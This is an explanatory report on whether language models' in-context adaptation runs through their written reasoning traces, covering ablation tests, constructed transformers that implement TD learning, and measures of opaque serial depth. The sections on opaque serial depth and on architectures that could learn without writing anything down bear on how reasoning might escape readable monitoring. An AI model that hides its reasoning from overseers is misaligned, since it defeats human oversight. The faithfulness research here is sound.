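# Testing whether a language model's adaptation to a task depends on its reasoning trace

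## In-context adaptation, reasoning traces and where learning could run

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and these normally stay fixed once the model is in use. The model can still improve at a task while working on it, because its context, the text it reads before producing each new token, accumulates worked examples, the results of earlier actions and the scores of earlier attempts. In-context adaptation is improvement that comes from this information, with no change to the weights.

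Many models also write out some reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. This makes it harder to tell how they adapt. After a failed attempt, a model might adapt through the numerical states that the network computes as it reads, without writing the lesson down. Or it might write the lesson down and then follow its own text. Rising scores alone can't distinguish the two, so researchers delete, truncate, reword or replace the written reasoning, or add errors to it, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

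### Adapting to a task and answering a question

A model can answer an exam question well by using skill it gained in training and the information in the question. Adaptation matters when the model lacks something it needs at the start. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a simple case of this, called FrozenLake-Obscure, in *Connect the Dots*. An agent, here a language model that acts step by step in an environment and reads the results, has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. It moves by choosing A, B, C or D, and each new environment assigns these letters to the four directions at random. The agent cannot work out the assignment from general skill, so if it starts with holes on three sides, its first move has a three in four chance of landing in one. It can, however, learn what the letters mean and use that knowledge on the next task in the same environment.

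The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on sequences of four such tasks. Between tasks, the model wrote a hint that was included in its prompt for the next task. Before training, it solved about 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. After training, it solved 45% and 76%. The rise from 18% to 45% on first tasks reflects better play before the model knows the letters. The gap between first and fourth tasks, which reflects adaptation, grew from 10 percentage points to 31.

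A model can be skilled at tasks without improving over a sequence of them. The same training also raised scores on a set of simulated terminal tasks, but the model did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In a grid-navigation environment, the larger Qwen3.6-27B, before any such training, did worse on later tasks than on the first because of the map information and hints that had accumulated in its prompt.

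Comparing a model's late and early performance within one context is an established way to measure adaptation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) did this for plain text prediction by taking the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, at the 500th token of a text and subtracting its loss at the 50th. A model that uses the preceding text well predicts the later token better than the earlier one.

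### Why training may produce a learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The weights can store the solution if every training task shares it, but stored solutions are of little use when the solution changes from one task instance to the next. Reward then depends on finding the solution to each instance. Training over many related instances may therefore produce a learning algorithm that runs within the context, using past observations and rewards to improve later behaviour without changing the weights.

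Two groups demonstrated this in 2016 with recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state (a list of numbers) from one time step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had a network play several episodes in each environment. They kept its hidden state between episodes and reset it for each new environment. The network received its own last action and the resulting reward as input. Because the environments differed, it could earn a high total reward only by combining the inputs it had received so far and adjusting its strategy to them. On slot-machine problems with five arms and 100 pulls, it averaged 78.7 units of reward, against 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strong expert-designed method.

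Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used a similar arrangement and evaluated the network on 300 new two-armed problems with its weights frozen. It did better than two standard algorithms for such problems, though not as well as the Gittins index. When they removed only the reward signal from the network's input, performance fell to chance. This would happen wherever the learning algorithm ran, because it would have no data about which arm was better.

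Researchers disagree about how much to read into such results. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a forum post about an interview with DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, relays the view that a second learning algorithm will arise whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the inputs come from a series of similar tasks. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that this is basic theory, because when an agent cannot see everything relevant at once, a good policy has to depend on the history of observations, and so it has to learn. Another commenter pointed out that a very simple rule could be enough, such as choosing whichever option gave the most reward over the last ten steps and picking at random one time in ten. Others answered that these networks come close to Bayesian inference, the optimal way of updating beliefs on evidence.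 If behaviour improves in a later experiment, that establishes that some history-dependent procedure exists but not which kind, since the term "learning algorithm" covers both the simple rule and the sophisticated one.

The networks of 2016 wrote no text, so any learning they did had to happen in their hidden states. Language models trained in a similar way can write, which makes it less clear where their learning happens. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, with three episodes on each instance and a reward for every success. It then tested them on two games absent from training. By the third episode, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind puzzles. A comparison model trained on the same games for success in single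 episodes reached 45% and 21%. Lin and colleagues describe the aim as an algorithm realised through the model's forward pass, the run of the network that produces each token. Yet they left the model's thinking mode on throughout, and in one of their sample mazes the model wrote a summary of its two failed routes before trying a third. The learning could have happened in the network's internal states, in the text it wrote, or partly in each.

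*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite arrangement. Its agent, built on Qwen3-4B, acted with thinking mode off, but after each failed episode it wrote a reflection that stayed in its context for the next. On Minesweeper, it succeeded within one attempt 44.1% of the time and within three attempts 74.4%. The strongest conventionally trained agent rose from 52.0% to 55.1%. This comparison is more informative than the first agent's rise alone, because extra attempts raise a cumulative success rate even when an agent learns nothing.

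### The candidate places

The event history, meaning the observations, actions and rewards recorded in the context, always supplies the data, but where the model turns those data into a better decision can vary. For example, suppose the history in FrozenLake-Obscure records that the agent chose A and moved left, and the agent is now trying to move left again.

The learning may happen in activations, the numerical states that the network computes during forward passes. As the network reads the record of the earlier move, it can form a state that links A with left. When the model produces the next action, attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier positions in the text) brings that state forward, and the model outputs A without having written anything about it. Depth limits this route, because a single forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which caps how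 many sequential steps of computation the model can perform before it outputs a token.

Current reasoning, the trace written just before the present decision, loosens that limit. For example, the model can write that A moved it left, read that sentence back as input, and base the next step on it. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) gives a formal case in which each written step performs one update of a standard learning rule. Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast with older recurrent networks, which produce a memory of fixed size with a fixed amount of computation, whereas a language model can think for longer and write more when the task requires it.

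Retained reasoning consists of traces or notes from earlier turns that are still in the context. For example, an agent that has already worked out what A means can read the note "A is left" instead of working it out again. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, distinguish retained reasoning, which supplies notes to consult, from current reasoning, which supplies computation at the moment of decision. An agent may have either without the other. The Minesweeper agent of Jiang and colleagues had retained reflections but no current reasoning when it acted. Qwen3's default chat format lets the model reason at every turn but removes the earlier reasoning from the prompt.

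Adaptation could also be split among activations, current reasoning and saved notes, and this may be the most likely arrangement for capable models. For example, activations might store which letters the agent has tried, while the agent plans its route in its current reasoning and reads the mapping from a note written during a previous task. These possibilities are not mutually exclusive, because forward passes produce every written word. Saying that a learning algorithm runs in the trace means that its intermediate results pass through the text, so the next step lacks its input if the text is removed.

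An agent can also learn through weight updates if its operator keeps training it while it works. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares this with adaptation in context. Across four benchmarks, adaptation in context gave the largest gain on its own, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights improved the average further. Experiments on reasoning traces hold the weights fixed, so the model cannot learn this way during them.

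### The operations

The usual tests come from work on single questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled the first systematic set of tests for faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes accurately represents the process that leads to its answer. They collected traces from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, altered the traces in four ways and recorded the effect on its answers. One of the four, the filler test, extended an earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues. Later researchers applied these tests to agents and added others that require a history.

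| Operation | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning (direct answering) | The whole current trace and the forward passes spent writing it | The event history, any retained reasoning, and the forward passes that read the context and produce the answer |
| Truncation | The current trace from a chosen point onward | The opening of the trace and the event history |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording of the trace | Its meaning, so far as the rewording preserves it, and the event history |
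| Corruption | The correctness of one or more steps | The steps before the error, the general style, and the event history |
| Filler | All task information in the trace | Extra token positions, with the computation they allow, and the event history |
| Trace swap | The match between the trace and the model's own situation | Fluent reasoning of the right kind, and the true event history |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | Traces and notes from previous turns | Observations, actions, rewards and the current trace |

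Several of these names cover more than one procedure, and the differences affect what a result means. Lanham and colleagues truncated a trace after each sentence, starting from an empty trace, and made the model answer immediately from what remained. For corruption, they had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then continued the reasoning from there, which gave it a chance to recover. Corrupting a complete trace and allowing no continuation is a harsher test, though it has the same name. For paraphrasing, a model reworded the opening of the trace without seeing the question, so it could not introduce a better answer.

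Replacing a reasoning trace with filler separates the effect of its content from the effect of the extra computation. Mouseli and Moayedi replace the model's reasoning with as many dots as it had tokens. The network can still compute at those positions, but it cannot write down an intermediate result and read it back. Mouseli and Moayedi also swap in reasoning that the model wrote for a different history, so the text conflicts with the record of events. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a similar experiment. The experimenters gave a model a misleading hint, copied the opening sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 completions.

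Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) define the deletion of earlier reasoning exactly in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*. They write each turn *t* as a pair (*c*, *s*), where *c* is the reasoning trace and *s* the actions, their results and the answer. Their operator removes *c* from a chosen set of past turns and leaves every *s* and the current turn's trace unchanged. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), on software-engineering agents, distinguishes between deleting the reasoning text, deleting the tool output, and deleting both along with the tool call. Only the first leaves the data intact. If tool output is deleted too, a drop in performance may show only that the model lost data, as when Wang and colleagues cut off the reward signal.

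Experimenters can apply any of these operations in two settings. In a fixed-history test, they save a context and complete it several times, changing only the reasoning supplied, so the evidence is the same in every condition. In a rollout, the agent runs through its environment from the start under one condition. Rollouts are closer to actual use, but an agent that loses its reasoning acts differently, which changes its event history. After several turns, the conditions may differ in their data as well as in their traces.

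### Adaptation gain

All of these operations are necessity tests: they remove or damage something and measure whether the behaviour survives. For a single question the measure is whether the answer changes or accuracy falls. For adaptation that is too coarse, because a model may need its trace to do the task at all, quite apart from any learning. Two definitions keep these apart:

- adaptation gain = late performance − early performance, within one context
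- dependence of adaptation on the trace = gain with the trace − gain without it

In a hypothetical example, a model answers questions of one type, with feedback after each, and the experimenter compares its accuracy at the start and end of the context. A and B are two possible outcomes of removing the reasoning trace.

| Condition (invented figures) | Early accuracy | Late accuracy | Adaptation gain | Dependence on the trace |
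|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 50% | 80% | 30 points | – |
| Ablated, case A | 35% | 65% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Ablated, case B | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 25 points |

In case A, the model is 15 points less accurate at both measurements but improves as much as before, so the trace helped it answer but was not needed for the improvement. In case B, the model starts at its usual accuracy but barely improves, so most of the gain depended on the trace. That alone does not establish that the learning algorithm ran in the trace. Average accuracy over the two measurements would be misleading, because it falls from 65% to 50% in case A and only to 52.5% in case B. The ablation in case A would therefore look more damaging, even though it left adaptation intact.

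Ceiling and floor effects can distort this measure. A ceiling effect arises when the intact model starts so high that it has little left to gain. If accuracy rose from 90% to 98% with the trace and from 60% to 85% without it, the dependence would be −17 points, which would suggest that reasoning held learning back, even though the intact model could not have gained more than 10 points. A floor effect arises when a model cannot work out any answer without writing. On four-option questions, it will stay near 25% early and late, so its gain will be about zero even if its activations have registered everything it could learn from the feedback.

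The comparison also depends on the scale. The intact gain and the gain in case A are equal in percentage points, but in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) they are 1.39 and 1.24. The dependence is also noisy because it combines four measurements. With 100 independent trials behind each accuracy figure, its standard error is between 9 and 10 points, so the 25 points of case B stand out from the noise but a dependence of 10 would not. The comparison is clearest when both conditions start from the same middling accuracy, as the intact condition and case B do.

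## Constructed models in which the place of learning is known

It is hard to establish where a large language model learns, and therefore hard to check the result of a necessity test on one. Theorists have built much smaller transformers by choosing the weights themselves and proving what the network computes. Some of these networks run the learning algorithm through a written trace, while others run it from layer to layer without writing anything. Because the place of learning is known in advance, these networks show how the tests behave in each case.

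### Gradient descent in written steps

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies linear regression. The context holds *n* examples, each with *d* numbers and a result. The result is the sum of the numbers after each is multiplied by a hidden coefficient. The coefficients are the same for every example in a context, and the model has to output them. Gradient descent finds them by starting from a guess of zero, measuring how far the guess's predictions are from the known results, and changing the guess slightly to reduce the error, then repeating the step from the new guess.

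Huang and colleagues studied a network with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism in ordinary transformers. They proved that when the network has to answer immediately, the best version of it performs exactly one step of gradient descent. One step is too few unless the examples far outnumber the coefficients. With the 10 coefficients and 20 examples used in their experiments, their formula implies that the squared error after the best single step is about 35% of the squared error from guessing zero.

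With a trace, the same layer can do much better. It outputs an improved guess, which becomes a new column of its input, and then improves that guess again. Each written step reduces the remaining error by roughly the same factor, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of *d*. In the experiments, the error was close to zero with 10 written steps and kept falling as the number of steps rose to 40.

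Huang and colleagues also proved that training can find these weights, given a suitable starting point and correct intermediate guesses to imitate. They proved that the network's errors stay bounded at test time, even though each step builds on its own slightly wrong guesses, and that it can run for more steps than it was trained on.

The trace contains gradient descent, which isn't surprising because the training data spelled it out line by line. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, Cai and Cao (2026) removed the teacher after a first stage of this kind and trained the network further with only the true coefficients as its target. The written steps came to closely approximate the Heavy-Ball method, a faster algorithm that adds a fraction of the previous move to each new one. The training data never contained an example of that method, so a trace can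 contain a learning algorithm that emerged during training.

### Temporal-difference learning in a written trace

In regression, the learner is given the right answers, whereas an agent usually has only rewards. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* covers learning from rewards for policy evaluation, in which an agent follows a fixed policy and estimates the value of each state. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step it is delayed.

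Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values by comparing neighbouring states. If the estimate for a state is right, it should on average equal the next reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. The difference between the two is the TD error, and each update changes the estimates to reduce it. Here a list of features *x* describes each state, and the estimated value is the dot product of *x* and a list of coefficients *w*, so learning means finding a good *w*.

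The prompt is a grid of numbers with one column for each recorded step of the agent and one for each entry in the trace.

| Row | Column for a recorded step | Column for trace entry *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | *x* | 0 |
| Features of the next state, times γ | γ*x′* | 0 |
| Reward | *R* | 1 |
| Current coefficients | 0 | *w*(*k*) |

The first trace entry holds *w*(0) = 0. A forward pass then does the following:

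1. Attention computes a score between the latest trace entry and each recorded step. With the chosen weights, the score is *R* + γ*w*·*x′* − *w*·*x*, which is exactly the TD error for that step under the current coefficients. The 1 in the trace column brings the reward into the sum.
2. The layer multiplies each score by the features *x* of that step and by a step size *a*, and averages the results over all recorded steps.
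3. The layer adds the average to *w*(*k*). The result is *w*(*k*+1), which the model appends to the prompt as the next trace entry.

The main theorem is that each written step equals one batch TD update, meaning an update that uses all the recorded steps at once. In compact form,

*w*(*k*+1) = *w*(*k*) + *a*(*b* − *A w*(*k*)).

*A* and *b* are averages over the event history. *A* combines the features of successive states, and *b* combines features with rewards. Both stay the same throughout the trace, and only *w* changes. The proof also shows that earlier trace entries do not contribute to the average, so each step depends only on the event history and the latest entry.

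The error shrinks geometrically as the trace grows, until it reaches a floor that depends on the amount of context. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error after *k* steps ≤ *C* × [(1 − *a*μ/2)^*k* × initial error + ε²],

where *C* and μ are positive constants of the problem and ε measures how far the averages in the history are from their true values. The floor, ε², falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of recorded steps *n* grows. Once the trace is long enough to reach it, further writing adds almost nothing, because the remaining error comes from the data.

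More data also helps little if the model cannot write a trace. A single update from zero gives *a* times *b*, which is generally the wrong answer even with unlimited experience. A comparison of early and late performance as the history grew would show a clear adaptation gain for the intact model, while the model restricted to one update would soon stop improving. This matches case B in the invented figures above, and in this model the learning algorithm does run in the trace.

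Training can also produce weights like these. In a small experiment on Boyan's chain, a standard ten-state test environment, the researchers trained all the entries of the network's two weight matrices on 5,000 randomly generated versions of the chain. The training signal was the accuracy of the value estimates. Across ten random seeds, the entries that the construction requires grew and the others stayed small. A further theorem shows that the constructed weights reach the global minimum of a related training loss as the number of written steps grows, but this does not guarantee that training finds them. The theory covers evaluating a fixed policy but not choosing better actions.

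### The same updates across layers

A network can perform nearly the same computation without writing anything. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) constructed a transformer in which each layer performs one batch temporal difference (TD) update and passes the result to the next, so a 15-layer network completes 15 updates in a single forward pass. They tested one such network on 300 randomly generated tasks without changing its weights, and its error fell as the context grew. Similar weights emerged when they trained a network only to estimate values accurately. They partially explain why this happens, but only for a single layer.

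*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the result by expressing the network's output as the product of the queried state's features and the coefficients reached after the last layer. A reader sees one estimated value, while the coefficients and all their earlier versions exist only in the activations.

Two networks could therefore receive the same history, apply the same kind of update the same number of times and improve at the same rate, even though one learns in its trace and the other in its activations. Removing the trace would distinguish them, because it would limit the first network to one update and would not affect the second, which writes no trace.

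### The tests applied to a known case

The smallest version of the written construction has a single number for *w*. The example below is an original illustration, derived from the published update, and does not appear in the paper. Suppose an environment has one state, which always leads back to itself and pays a reward of 1 each time, and the discount factor is 0.5. The true value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2. With a single feature equal to 1, *A* is 0.5 and *b* is 1. If the step size *a* is also 1, the update becomes

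*w*(*k*+1) = *w*(*k*) + 1 − 0.5 *w*(*k*).

Starting from 0, the model writes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, halving the error at each step. In the table, the model's answer is the last value it produces. Corruption and the interventions listed after it begin when the latest value written is 1.5.

| Intervention | Values the model then writes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten steps | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … 1.998 | Error of 0.002 |
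| Truncation after one step, or no trace | 1 | Error of 1 |
| Filler of any length, with *w* = 0 in every slot | 1 | Error of 1 |
| Corruption of 1.5 to −2, then continuation | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | Three extra steps |
| Corruption of 1.5 to −2, then an immediate answer | 0 | Error of 2 |
| Swap of 1.5 for 6 from another problem, then continuation | 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, … | Three extra steps |
| Deletion of every trace entry except the latest | 1.75, 1.875, … | No cost |
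| Deletion of the event history, with the trace left in place | 1.5, 1.5, … | Learning stops |

Truncation and filler tests both give the correct result for this one-layer network. Each filler slot computes only the same first update, and there is no later layer to use the results. A deeper network might make better use of them, so researchers also run filler experiments on large models.

Corrupting the trace gives a more misleading result. The false entry raises the model's error from 0.5 to 4, and the next three updates halve it back to 0.5. If the model has room for ten more steps, its final answer barely changes. The model uses the false value as the starting point for its next update, but an experimenter who saw only the answers might conclude that it did not use its trace. It recovers because the event history is still available and every update pulls *w* towards the answer that history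 implies. If the model has to answer immediately, the false entry makes its answer worse than having no trace would.

Deleting trace entries could mislead in the same way. The model can lose nine of its ten entries without any effect, because the latest one contains everything the next update needs. But the Heavy-Ball method of Cai and Cao uses the last two values, so a model that runs it needs both. Losing one may still change the result only slightly. If each update in the example also added a tenth of the previous move, the model would write 1, 1.6 and 1.86, and losing that extra term at the third step would give 1.8 instead of 1.86.

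A trace can therefore carry the whole learning algorithm even when the model still adapts in some tests that corrupt or delete trace content. In this case, stopping the chain of updates reveals the trace's role, as does damaging the latest value too late for the model to repair it.

### How much learning fits between readable tokens

The layered construction performs one update per layer, so the number of layers limits how many updates it can make in a forward pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this kind of limit into a general measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text.

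To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. Summing four numbers takes three additions but counts as two, because the circuit can do the first two in parallel. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. In a language model that writes ordinary text, each path starts and ends at tokens, because people can read them.

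In a transformer, results move upward from layer to layer and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but they can return from the top layer to the bottom only as an output token. Long serial computation therefore has to pass through text. A longer context gives the network more to process in parallel but hardly lengthens the chain of serial steps. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the calculated bound on that chain is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* operations, where *T* is the number of tokens. Doubling the context adds only 20 operations, and the bound at the model's maximum context length is 11,662.

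If a learning algorithm needs more sequential steps than this, the model has to put intermediate results into tokens. An agent's actions and their recorded results are also tokens, so part of a long computation could pass through the event history instead of a reasoning trace.

The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a standard that developers can apply before they train a model. Tokens count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-understandable material, if nobody has since extended its outputs beyond that material, and if nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and context length *S*, they estimate the depth as

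*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 4,920.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models with an ordinary written trace. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graph of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Other designs could be much deeper. A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before each token, multiplies the depth by the number of loops. A model that feeds its internal state back into its first layer for 1,000 steps has 1,000 times the depth of one forward pass, and it could run a very long learning algorithm without writing any of it down.

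These figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so both groups calculate the depth of a circuit they can describe. Even an exact figure would measure only a model's capacity. A depth of several thousand operations is enough for many TD updates in a forward pass, but the model might use that depth for something else, or write out steps it could have computed internally.

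The number of steps one algorithm takes is also a poor guide to the number the task requires. In the scalar example, the update brings the error below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps. If the discount factor were 0.99 and the step size stayed at 1, it would take 459 steps. Yet a model could get the exact answer immediately by dividing *b* by *A*. A task requires writing only if every method of solving it is too long for one forward pass. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, complexity theorists believe that some problems, including planning in general decision problems, have no shallow solution, but this belief rests on unproved conjectures.

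### The distance from deployed models

The constructed networks are far simpler than deployed language models, and the biggest mathematical difference is in their attention. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into positive weights that add up to one, while the constructed networks use linear attention, which leaves the scores unchanged. The written TD construction needs linear attention because its scores are TD errors, which are negative whenever the current estimate is too high. Softmax cannot produce negative weights, so the construction does not carry over directly to standard attention.

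Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, call the linear simplification "unrealistic" and prove a version of the layered result for softmax attention, though they had to change the algorithm to do so. Their attention weights measure how similar two states are, and the layers use separate rows as memory for the quantities that make up the TD error. Their guarantee that the error shrinks also requires most of each state's attention weight to be on itself (more than 95% with a discount factor of 0.9). The result brings learning across layers closer to real transformers, but the corresponding proof for a written trace still uses linear attention.

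Softmax networks may also have more difficulty learning such algorithms. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment with SARSA, a method related to TD learning that estimates the value of actions and can therefore improve a policy. The linear-attention network matched the teacher algorithm after training on 5,000 tasks, while softmax networks with one or two attention heads stopped improving early. After 100 training tasks, the linear network had an average return of 0.290 on new problems, against 0.076 and 0.104 for the softmax networks. This gap is consistent with the fact that a softmax head cannot represent the SARSA update exactly. The result is compatible with the proof of Xie and colleagues, who designed a new update to suit softmax.

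The network trained on Boyan's chain was also far smaller than a deployed model. It had one layer and 200 adjustable weights, and its context was a prepared grid of 30 recorded steps with three features per state. A deployed model has many layers and billions of weights, and its history comes as ordinary text.

The "written" steps in these proofs also differ from ordinary writing, because each is a list of exact real numbers, rather than words, that the network feeds back to itself. By the standard of Sheffield and colleagues, they would count as hidden reasoning, because their meaning did not come from training on human-understandable material. A language model would have to write the same values in words or digits and would lose some precision. In the scalar example, this loss would matter little. If the model rounded every entry to one decimal place, the total rounding error would be at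 most 0.1, because each step halves the error carried over from earlier steps. More error would build up with an update that shrinks it more slowly.

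## Learning from examples and rewards with reasoning on and off

The simplest way to test whether a model needs its reasoning trace is to forbid the whole trace and compare the result with ordinary performance. In the constructed networks, removing the trace stopped the learning whenever the algorithm ran in the trace. Results for large language models are more mixed. Many learn a rule from worked examples better when they answer immediately. When they have to learn from the rewards of their own actions, they explore less without a trace.

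### Learning a rule from examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine datasets, prompting each model either to answer without any explanation or to reason first. Each item shows between 2 and 14 input-output pairs that follow one hidden rule, and the model must give the output for a new input. The examples are the same in both conditions and contain no reasoning.

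| Dataset | What the model has to produce | Direct answering | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | A transformed grid of symbols | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | The same, with small grids | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| 1D-ARC | The same, with single rows | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | The missing entry in a pattern | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| SCAN | A command as a series of actions | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | A phrase of invented words, translated | 20.9% | 17.2% |
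| COGS | A sentence in a formal language | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | An English sentence in an artificial language | 37.7% | 34.2% |
| List Function | A transformed list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% |

Direct answering beat reasoning by 5.1 percentage points on average, a relative advantage of 20%. Reasoning did better in only 16 of the 142 model-dataset pairs. More elaborate prompts did even worse. A ReAct prompt, which asks for alternating thoughts, actions and observations, scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and a Tree-of-Thought prompt, which asks the model to imagine three experts conferring, scored 9.6 points below.

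These averages measure how well the models perform, not how much they improve with evidence. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 3 to 15 on two datasets, COGS and List Function, and direct answering's lead grew as they added examples. If we treat accuracy with few examples as early performance and accuracy with many as late performance, the adaptation gain was larger without the trace, so the dependence of adaptation on the trace was negative.

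The choice of scale could explain some of this. But a model has almost no chance of producing the right list of numbers without learning something from the examples, and these models did so 44.6% of the time without a trace, so this kind of learning did not require a written trace.

### Meaningless text in place of reasoning

One possible explanation is that a trace makes the examples harder to use by separating them from the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models write filler text before they answered. The models either recited one, two, four or eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down to 1 from 50, 100, 200 or 400, at about 3 tokens per number. The filler was therefore about 150 to 1,200 tokens long, compared with 150 to 500 for an ordinary trace.

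Accuracy generally fell as the meaningless text grew longer, except with the countdown on COGS, where the models often refused to count down from 200 or 400. Meaningless text has raised accuracy on some arithmetic and recall tasks, though. On MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after meaningless text than after real reasoning, even when the meaningless text was longer. The distance between the examples and the answer therefore cannot be the only cause, which suggests that the content of the reasoning made some answers worse.

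In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved each model's reasoning in front of the examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer, and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was well above that of ordinary reasoning but below that of direct answering with no reasoning in the prompt.

This second experiment changed the content of some traces as well as their position. When a trace already stated an answer, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, delete the answer before they moved the text. A model that has just written a wrong answer is likely to repeat it, so part of the improvement may have come from the deletion rather than the move.

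### Inferring the rule and applying it

A model that learns through its trace has to work out the rule from the examples and then apply it to the new input. Zheng and colleagues tested these two steps separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. In one prompt, they showed the model the examples and asked for the rule. In another, they gave it the true rule and asked it to apply it. They checked the inferred rules on List Function by running them as Python code, and those on MiniSCAN with a language model whose verdicts agreed with human ones 97% of the time.

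All six models were better at applying a rule than at inferring one. On List Function, the share of items on which models both inferred and applied the rule correctly was close to their accuracy with an ordinary trace, as expected if models answer by inferring the rule and then applying it. On MiniSCAN, both stages succeeded on only 5.32% of items, while accuracy with a trace was 16.65%.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that two processes produce an answer given after a trace. The explicit process states a rule and follows it. The implicit process, which also operates in direct answering, picks up the pattern through the network's activations. They argue that reasoning hurts performance because the explicit process often supplies a wrong rule, and because the trace weakens the implicit process by adding distance between the examples and the answer.

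In one sample answer, Llama 3.1 405B's final answer did not match the function it had written. The hidden rule was to keep every number after the first zero. The model wrote a long, incorrect function that would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but then gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this example. The stages ran in separate prompts, so a model that failed to state the rule in those prompts may have stated it correctly in its ordinary trace. A partly wrong rule can also give the right answer. In the MiniSCAN sample, the model misunderstood a word that means "swap the two parts", but every part of that input translated into copies of the same word, so swapping the parts did not change the answer.

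The researchers also sorted the correct answers by which process could have produced them. They counted the explicit process as successful if the model had stated the right rule, and the implicit process as successful if the model also answered correctly without reasoning. Cases in which only the implicit process succeeded outnumbered cases in which only the explicit process did by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN.

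This imbalance would appear regardless of how the answers were produced, because direct answering succeeds more often than the explicit route. As a rough guide, if the two succeeded independently on 20.9% and 5.3% of MiniSCAN items, the ratio across all items would be about 4.7 to 1. The counts are therefore compatible with the two-process account but do little to confirm it. A stronger test, like those that use trace swaps, would change the rule in the trace and check whether the answer changed too.

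### Models trained to reason at length

The 16 models reasoned because they were prompted to. Models trained to write long traces can propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it, which should make their explicit reasoning stronger. Zheng and colleagues tested three such models on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 18.7% and Alibaba's QwQ-32B 13.5%, while four ordinary models that answered directly averaged between 22.5% and 28.4%. DeepSeek-R1 did better, and it can be compared more closely with V3 because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model.

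| Model and condition | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answering | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted to reason | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |

Prompted reasoning halved V3's accuracy, but R1 recovered all of the lost accuracy with far longer traces. If distance from the examples were the main problem, R1 should have done worst of the three. The two-process account can explain this result if better rules compensated for the greater distance, but the comparison cannot test that explanation because both the quality and the length of the reasoning changed.

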